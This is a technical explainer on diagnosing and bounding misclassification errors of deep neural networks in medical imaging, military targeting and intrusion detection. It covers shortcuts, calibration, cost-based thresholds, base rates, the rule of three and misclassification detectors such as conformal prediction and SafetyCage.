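# Explaining misclassifications of deep neural networks in healthcare, defence and cybersecurity

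## What a misclassification is and what it means to explain one

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a scan, a radar image or a program file, into an answer by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers supply a large set of examples with known answers instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its outputs match those answers. Many networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as benign or malignant, tank or truck, harmless or malicious.

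A misclassification occurs when a model assigns a case to the wrong class. Investigators can rarely observe the correct class directly, so they compare the model's output with a reference label, the answer they take as correct for that case, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's reading. A glossary from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines the reference standard behind such labels as the "best available method" for establishing the true state of the thing under examination. The best available method can still be wrong, and some apparent model errors turn out to be errors in the label.

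### How an input becomes a decision

Each layer of a network consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example with the inputs 0 and 1 and all biases at zero. One neuron has the weights 4 and 1, so its sum is 1. Its neighbour has the weights 0 and −2, so its sum is −2. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice for the fixed function, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the two neurons pass 1 and 0 to the next layer, which repeats the process.

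The last layer has one neuron per class. Its values are the class scores, also called logits, and the model assigns the class with the highest score. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and the sum is over all classes. If a chest X-ray gets a score of 3 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first score were 5, the probability of pneumonia would be 0.98. The probability of the winning class is the model's confidence. It is a rescaled score, and nothing in the formula ties it to how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if the two agree. In the FDA's example, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom such a model gives a 20% probability of breast cancer have the disease.

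A probability becomes a decision through a threshold. A hospital might flag every film on which the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.5. Suppose it does so for 1,000 films, 100 of which show pneumonia according to the reference label (the numbers are invented):

| | Reference label: pneumonia | Reference label: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the film | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
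| Model does not flag it | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The model's 55 misclassifications consist of 45 false positives, which are healthy cases it flagged as diseased, and 10 false negatives, which are diseased cases it missed. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model finds, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly classifies as healthy, 855 of 900, or 95%. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* points out that which class counts as positive is a convention. In malware detection, it is normally the malicious class. How high sensitivity and specificity must be depends on how common the disease is and on the consequences of each kind of error.

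Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch more pneumonia cases and raise more false alarms. A diseased film with a probability of 0.3 would change from a false negative to a true positive, even though the network was the same. So the chosen threshold may be the cause of an error, and someone who studied only the network would miss this.

Operators also set confidence thresholds, so that the system acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested several such rules on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. One rule measured how evenly the network spread its probability over the classes and rejected answers where the spread was too even. It accepted 84.82% of the images, and 2.05% of those were wrong, compared with about 7% of all the images. The rule therefore still accepted roughly 174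 errors, a quarter of the total. That proportion will differ elsewhere, since the experiment covers one dataset and one training run, but the accepted errors are the troublesome ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes how such errors propagate silently when a system accepts confident predictions automatically.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia. Its sickest patients cannot walk to the X-ray room, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the film. In the training data, most of the pneumonia films have this mark and few of the other films do. The mark is also easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung. A patient with clear lungs then has an X-ray in bed after a hip operation, and the network classifies it as pneumonia with a confidence of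 0.97.

The mark has become a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the answer and a feature that should not matter for the task. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that link. Finding the mark on most of the pneumonia films would therefore be a reason to suspect that the network relies on it, but would not confirm it. According to the survey, models readily take shortcuts because training requires only low error on the examples and does not specify how to reach the answer, so a model tends to use an easy or less noisy feature instead of the intended one.

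*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case close to the invented one. A pneumonia classifier did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could combine this with how common pneumonia was there. An ordinary test, on scans from the same hospitals, would not have exposed the problem. In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to guessing when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned to use location rather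 than shape.

Now suppose that a second hospital buys the pneumonia network, and all of its machines print the mark. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Here the shift turns an occasional error into a flood of false positives. But the patient with the hip operation was a victim of the shortcut in the first hospital, with no shift at all, and a shift can also do damage where no one has found a shortcut. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, report such a case from a collection of 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. When models trained on one scanner maker's images or one scanning protocol met images from another, their AUC fell by 0.05 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative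 one; 0.5 is chance.)

A network can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved for a broad class of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and far enough out in any direction it behaves like a single linear function. The gap between its class scores therefore almost always grows with distance, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence near one. Confidence also leaves out much of what the network has computed. In one image model that Shin and Kim examined, the layer before the class scores describes each picture with 768 numbers. At any given picture, a small change to those numbers alters the confidence in only one direction out of 768. A picture can be quite untypical of its assigned class in the other 767 directions without any visible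 drop in confidence.

### Five questions inside "why did it fail?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and notes that every why-question presupposes a fact. "Why did the network wrongly report pneumonia?" presupposes that the report was wrong. If the panel that supplied the reference label missed a real shadow, there is no error to explain. Even when the error is real, "why" can stand for at least five questions in the case of the patient with the hip operation, and a good answer to one may be useless for another.

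**Which part of the input mattered?** An attribution map usually answers this by giving each part of the image a score, and here the corner mark would score high. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) gives an example that uses words instead of a map. A model had classified a picture of a jay as a little blue heron, and the method identified "wetland habitat" as the influence. Most of the heron pictures in the training data show wetlands, so the background is a likely cause, but confirming this would require changing the background and watching the class scores.

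**What change would correct the answer?** A counterfactual answers this question. It is a version of the input changed just enough to change the model's output, such as the same film without the mark. People who build AI products know that an answer to the previous question may not answer this one. In the interviews behind *Questioning the AI* (2020), one of them described a tool that forecast that a garment would not sell and gave its boot cut as the reason. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better, but the tool could not show this.

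**Which training examples produced the mistake?** Answering this question means examining the training data rather than the film, in this case the bedside films of patients with pneumonia. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces the misclassification of a sheep as a dog to two kinds of training image, one showing a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and the other showing both a dog and a sheep.

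**Which other cases fail in the same way?** If the network also gives false alarms on other healthy patients with bedside films, these cases form an error group. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines the property behind such a group as one for which, within a class, the error rate is much higher among cases that have it than among cases that lack it. Counting the false alarms on bedside films is therefore not enough, because their rate must be compared with the rate for healthy patients with other films.

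An explanation can identify which parts of the network produced the error. For example, a few neurons might respond to the mark and raise the pneumonia score. A coarser explanation identifies only the stage that failed. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) divides a model into an encoder, which turns the image into a numerical summary, and a head, which turns the summary into a class. When both are at fault, the method attributes the error to the encoder, because repairing the encoder means redoing the head anyway. This rule is sensible for planning a repair, but it understates how often the head is wrong.

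Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components have much in common, although separate research communities developed them. All three kinds of method work by changing something and measuring the effect, following gradients (how fast the output changes as something else changes), or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one. Their answers are still not interchangeable. An attribution map that highlights the mark gives a radiologist reason to distrust this alarm, but it does not show an engineer which films to add to the training set.

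### One case or a pattern, convincing or true

Even a correct explanation of one film may not describe how the network treats other films. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference with a loan model. One applicant's income may be enough to determine the decision, so that anyone with the same income would probably get the same answer whatever their age. For other applicants, the decision may depend on how several features combine. Similarly, the network may classify the hip patient's film by its corner mark but rely on lung tissue for most other films. Evidence for a general pattern has to come from many cases, including ones that the model classified correctly.

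The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness causes the most trouble. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. The paper illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about a tool that highlights parts of a text to explain a classifier's answers. The tool highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

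Plausibility is an especially poor guide to faithfulness when the model is wrong. A doctor may accept a map that highlights the patient's left lung because it suggests a reasonable mistake, such as detecting a shadow where there was none, while a map that highlights the corner of the film looks absurd but may be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation loses something by simplifying the model, so they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

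### What errors cost, and the order of work

In healthcare, a false negative can delay treatment until it is less likely to succeed, and a false positive can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or unnecessary drugs. In cybersecurity, a missed malicious file can let an intruder in, while false alarms block legitimate programs and take up the time of analysts who must check them.

In defence, a misclassification may kill someone, and outsiders can seldom establish what part a model played. The Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander then called in an attack. The friends died and the worker lost an arm. The summary does not establish that a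 misclassification caused the attack, and the Pentagon never released the results of its second review. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

Huang and colleagues borrow a practice from aviation and car making, in which a manufacturer shows before release that a product meets its requirements, and investigators explain unexpected behaviour afterwards. For a classifier, the first step is to decide how much error the task can tolerate and how many cases it takes to show that the model stays within that limit. When an error turns up, the investigator checks the reference label and the input before attributing the error to the network. The investigator then looks for a cause by examining parts of the input, changes that would correct the answer, the training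 data and similar failures. The explanation needs its own test, preferably an experiment that alters the suspected cause, and a separate trial of whether it helps users catch the model's errors. The model's owner can then decide whether to keep, restrict, repair or withdraw it.

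## How much error is tolerable and how much evidence that demands

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

A limit on errors has to start from what each kind of error costs, because false positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turned the two costs into a decision threshold. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the case (recalling the patient, blocking the file, ordering the strike) is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so over many such cases it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Holding back is a mistake with probability p and costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is therefore no worse than holding back when

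(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to quantify the harm of a missed cancer on its own. If missing a disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and a doctor should follow up even a patient who is very probably healthy. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, the threshold is 99/100, and a commander should hold fire even at a probability of 0.98. Little error is tolerable in either task, but the first needs a low threshold and the second a high one. A hospital that demanded high confidence before following up, because the stakes were high, would send home many patients who had the disease.

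The ratio is a judgement about harm made before the arithmetic, and it is easy to get wrong. If correct decisions have costs too, as when a true alarm still leads to a painful biopsy, each C is the extra cost of the error over the correct decision. Elkan warns that people often measure these costs from different starting points. His example is a published cost table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it counted early treatment as a benefit of finding a disease and also counted the loss of early treatment as a cost of missing it.

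The threshold also assumes that p is a real probability. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, one can in theory set the threshold from the cost ratio if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A network's confidence is not guaranteed to be calibrated, and small discrepancies matter most near 0 and 1. If a targeting model is right only 97% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, three out of 100 such strikes would be wrong instead of one. At the cost ratio above, carrying out all 100 would do about three times as much harm as withholding them all.

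A model that is well calibrated on its training data can still give probabilities that are far too high in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest in odds. Suppose half of the training cases had the disease, so the prior odds were 1 to 1, and the network gives a new patient a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the patient's odds shrink to 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083. The correction holds only if diseased and healthy cases each look the same in the clinic as in the training data, which would no longer be true if the scanner changed.

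### Rare targets and false alarms

The same thing happens in whole populations. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. It finds 90 of the 100 sick people and raises false alarms on 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Now suppose a network monitor examines a million events, 20 of which belong to attacks, and detects 99% of the attack events while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

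| | Disease screening | Network monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real positives | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | about 20 |
| False alarms | 990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.3% | 1.9% |

The monitor has much higher sensitivity and specificity, yet each of its alarms is less likely to be correct because the base rate is lower. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong to the class being looked for. Overall accuracy hides this problem because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of these events.

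Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two daily intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means that only about 2% of alarms are real. The rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of alarms are real. At that rate, 58% are still real if the detector finds only 70% of intrusive records. False alarms therefore limit the system much more than missed attacks do. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

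He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change greatly. With ten times as many attack events, only about one in six of the monitor's alarms would be right. Erbacher revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and concluded that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones. This is sound advice for anyone explaining errors, because an alarm picked at random from such a system will almost always be a misclassification.

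A system can still be useful when few of its alarms are correct. In the screening example, 8.3% of the people with an alarm are sick. That is above the 5% threshold, so following them up is worthwhile on average if a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but 8.3% would be too low to justify a military strike.

### Error rates of systems in use

Public counts of false alarms are unusually complete for police facial recognition. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and raises an alert when a similarity score passes a threshold. The score is not a probability, so the cost formula does not apply to it directly. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about three per million faces.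 That rate is below 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson doubted an intrusion detector could reach.

The British Transport Police then tried the technology at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. That is again about three false alerts per million faces. One event is a weak basis for a rate, but the false positive rate was much the same in both operations, even though 99.5% of the alerts were right in the earlier one and none were right at the stations. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the station cameras or the cameras missed those who did, and the counts don't show which.

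The choice of denominator can also change how common errors appear. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists six alerts, one of them false, from about 3,500 faces at Cricklewood on 3 August. The police divide false alerts by faces, which gives an official false alert rate of 0.028%, whereas dividing by alerts gives 17%. The record has no column for wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, so nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity from it.

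Medical trials can measure both missed cases and false alarms because doctors follow up the patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI software. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them to spot cancers. In the group without it, two radiologists read every examination. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with the software therefore still missed about one cancer in five. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives figures from an earlier analysis of the trial, in which 2.2% of the women in the software group were recalled for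 further tests and 6.1 per 1,000 had a cancer detected. Only about 28% of the recalled women therefore had cancer, despite the high specificity.

Those rates are for radiologists working with software, not for a network on its own. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a network alone on 115,973 British screening cases. The network found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first radiologist to read the images, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. For both, about one recall in seven was correct.

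Some missed cancers may have no visible cause to explain. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 cancers found between screening rounds. A network had scored 19 of them as low risk, and radiologists who reviewed the images of those 19 judged 12 to be true negatives. Studying the network is unlikely to reveal why it missed a tumour that specialists cannot see even in hindsight.

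Much less public data exists for military systems. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relays older Bloomberg figures, in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Project Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The figures do not include false positives, which matter most for a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms remains classified.

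Casualty counts cannot establish a classifier's error rate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures for the two years before and after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", where strikes had previously required "near certainty". Loosening that requirement can increase civilian deaths even if the classifier is no worse.

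### How many cases without an error

Suppose that a model has made no errors at all in a test. How high could its true error rate still be? Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains a rule that he credits to the statistician Hanley. If the error rate is r and the cases are independent, the probability of getting through n cases without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one for which this probability is 5%:

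(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.00. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n test cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the 1-in-1,000 claim requires roughly 4,700 cases.

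Eypasch wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. He applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. When a developer reports a perfect score on 25 test images, the true error rate could also be as high as 12 in 100.

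Only cases in which the error could have occurred count towards n. Testing how often a system misses disease requires patients who have the disease, and at a prevalence of 1% a tester has to screen about 300,000 people to find 3,000 of them. In MASAI, the 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 98.4% to 98.6%, while the one for sensitivity, in the group with the software, ran from 76.4% to 84.2%. The interval for sensitivity was wider because the trial had many more healthy women than women with cancer.

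For the strike, even the modest claim that fewer than 1 in 100 recommendations above the threshold are wrong requires 300 error-free recommendations. Someone must also establish what was really at each target.

The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual error rate. If one device has passed 300 cases and another 3,000, the first has a bound ten times as high, but nothing in the data suggests that it is more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds can be counterproductive when people use them in later decisions, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Both objections are fair reasons to use more evidence where it exists, but they do not make a small test with no errors stronger evidence.

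### When the count misleads

The rule of three doesn't hold when cases are not independent. Suppose a test set has 3,000 frames of drone video but only 30 vehicles, with 100 frames of each. If the network always gives a vehicle the same class in every frame, the test contains 30 independent cases and the bound is about 10%, not 0.1%. Repeated scans of one patient and near-copies of one malicious program also make a test set seem larger than it is.

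Distribution shift weakens the evidence more, because the error bound applies only to cases like those in the test. A test on tanks in summer fields, however large, cannot rule out the drop to 30% in snow. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when an external validation found an AUC of only 0.63. In cybersecurity, attackers look for inputs that the detector gets wrong, so future attacks are not a random draw from past ones.

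An update changes the model itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one program for reading mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. The two versions barely differed on cancers that appeared between screenings. A buyer could not have known from tests of the older version that the update would be an improvement.

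Even a correct average error rate may be a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose the pneumonia network from the previous section makes 100 errors on 100,000 films, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 50 of those errors are on the 1,000 films of patients X-rayed in bed. The error rate on bedside films is 5%, fifty times the average, and the patient with the hip operation is in that group. Facial recognition may have a similar problem. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. With so few errors, though, a test could easily miss a real imbalance.

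Splitting the data further does not solve the problem. The hip patient is also elderly, had the X-ray at night and was lying at an angle. Each added condition makes the group more similar to the patient but leaves fewer films in it, until there are none left to calculate an error rate from.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation can show which of those conditions matter. If investigators have good evidence that the corner mark drives the false alarms, they know to test bedside films of healthy patients. Bedside films make up 1% of all films in the example above, so a random sample would need about 300,000 films to include 3,000 of them. A tester who knows what to look for can collect the 3,000 directly. This makes it practical to bound the error rate on the films where the weakness is suspected, but the error rate on all other films remains as uncertain as before.

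A confirmed shortcut is also strong evidence against a model. Once engineers have shown that the mark raises the pneumonia score, they do not need a large trial to reject the claim that good test results at one hospital will hold at another where every machine prints the mark.

Using an explanation as evidence that a model is safe is much harder. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining an error-free test with earlier evidence through a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. If the earlier evidence is worth 2,000 error-free cases, another 1,000 bring the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 1,000. This is reasonable when the earlier evidence comes from tests on a very similar system, but there is no obvious way to convert a heatmap that highlights the lungs into a number of error-free cases.

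Explaining individual decisions also covers only a sample of them. If engineers explain 1,000 independent decisions and find no sign of a shortcut, the rule of three implies that the network could still rely on one in up to 3 of every 1,000 decisions. This bound assumes that the explanation method never misses a shortcut. If the method detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 per 1,000. Borra and colleagues describe explanation methods for cancer imaging as unstable and of limited fidelity to the model's logic, so the detection rate is also in doubt.

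*To explain or not to explain?* presents the case for relying on validated accuracy instead of explanations, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. That case is strong for a screening programme with hundreds of thousands of patients and reliable follow-up, but weaker for the strike, where the necessary test cases may never exist. An explanation can still give a commander grounds to reject a detection, for instance because the network responded to a shadow beside the vehicle, but it cannot raise a probability of 0.97 to the required 0.99. Without independent evidence about the target, the commander must hold fire under that threshold.

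## Detecting errors and ruling out wrong labels and bad inputs

A test can bound how often a model will be wrong, but it cannot show which individual answers are wrong in use. When the model answers, the biopsy that would confirm a diagnosis has not been done, and nobody has analysed the suspicious file. Operators therefore use a misclassification detector, a second program that scores each answer and flags those that score too low. A flagged answer is only suspected to be wrong, and someone has to rule out a wrong label or a bad input before anyone looks for a cause inside the network.

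### Confidence as a warning

The simplest detector flags predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers call this the maximum-probability baseline, and its quality depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUC measures this as the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from Hanoi. Among the networks' positive predictions, confidence separated right from wrong with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.69. Confidence is still useful, since keeping the more confident half of one network's positive predictions in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to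 42%.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores for detecting errors on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced methods consistently beat the baseline. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) added distribution shifts and found much the same. Averaging the network's output over several runs, each with random neurons switched off, helped slightly on most tasks, but no method was reliable enough for clinical use.

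Another way to detect errors is to alter the input slightly and see whether the network's answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried six mild changes, including small rotations, blur and noise. On ordinary images, this check detected errors less well than confidence did in every family of models, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. It worked better than confidence against deliberate attacks, distinguishing attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the attacks had made the network more confident. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, although far fewer of the attacks then succeed.

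### Calibration does not find errors

In Gogulapati's experiment with small photographs, average confidence on 1,000 images was 0.981, but only 92.4% of the answers were right. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every class score by the same number before softmax. For the X-ray with scores of 3 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, dividing both by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. Engineers use labelled cases to choose the divisor so that confidence matches accuracy on average.

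That makes the probabilities more suitable for a threshold based on costs, but it does not help to find errors. With two classes, the ranking of the films does not change, so the same films come up for review first. In an extreme case, a model that is right on 92% of films and reports a confidence of 0.92 for each of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot be used to tell the errors from the correct predictions. Bungert and colleagues make the more general point that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many confident errors that nobody notices.

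### Distance from the training data

Confidence scores leave out some information, so many detectors examine the output of the layer before the class scores. They measure how far the output for a new image is from the outputs for the training images. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

However, a network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and familiar ones wrongly. Across 77 shifted test sets, Shin and Kim measured an AUC of 0.49 for a plain nearest-neighbour distance on one image network, against 0.85 for confidence. Their explanation is that such distances mostly measure how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects.

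Their own detector, CANARY, is designed to capture information that confidence misses. It stores only the training images that the network classified correctly and removes the 512 directions in which their descriptions vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far a new image lies from stored images of the class that the network assigned. It then combines this distance with confidence, using a weight tuned on ordinary validation images. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on a network whose confidence was a relatively poor guide to errors, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on one whose confidence was a better guide. Gogulapati combined confidence with a simpler distance and found that this detected errors less well than confidence alone.

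### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single class and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For example, a hospital that wants the set to contain the correct class 90% of the time could calibrate the method on 999 labelled films that were not used in training.

1. For each film, it computes 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A high result means that the network did badly on that film.
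2. It sorts the 999 results and takes the 900th smallest. Say this is 0.7.
3. For a new film, it keeps every class for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.7, that is, every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

A film with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 gets the single answer "pneumonia", while one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both classes and goes to a radiologist.

If the new film is like the 999 others, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls above the 900th place is at most 100 in 1,000, so the set misses the correct class at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated. It does assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that, in practice, new cases have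 to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

The guarantee is also limited because it covers all films together, including those that receive both classes and are therefore automatically right. If 20% of films receive both classes and the sets miss the right class on 10% of all films, every miss falls among the other 80%, so one in eight of the single answers is wrong. The error rate is not guaranteed within each class either. If 10% of films show pneumonia, a procedure that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right on 90% of films but would miss every patient with the disease. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about subgroups of patients.

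Distribution shift can void conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of classes is enough, even if the images of each class stay the same. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used tabular COVID-19 data and a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data, but from 12% to 100% on the later test data. A hospital can recalibrate with its own labelled cases. It can also screen out unfamiliar inputs and apply conformal prediction to the rest, as the TRUECAM system does for slides of lung tissue in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025).

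### SafetyCage: a flag followed by an exploration

None of these scores gives a reason for a flag. SafetyCage, a framework from 2025, adds a second stage for that purpose. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, let the user choose any detector and set its threshold on data that the classifier was not trained on. They choose the threshold that gives the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

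MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here a true positive (TP) is a wrong answer that the detector flags, and a false positive (FP) is a correct answer that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a correct answer that it does not flag, and a false negative (FN) is a wrong answer that it does not flag. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Accuracy would be as misleading here as it is for rare attacks, because a good classifier rarely makes errors.

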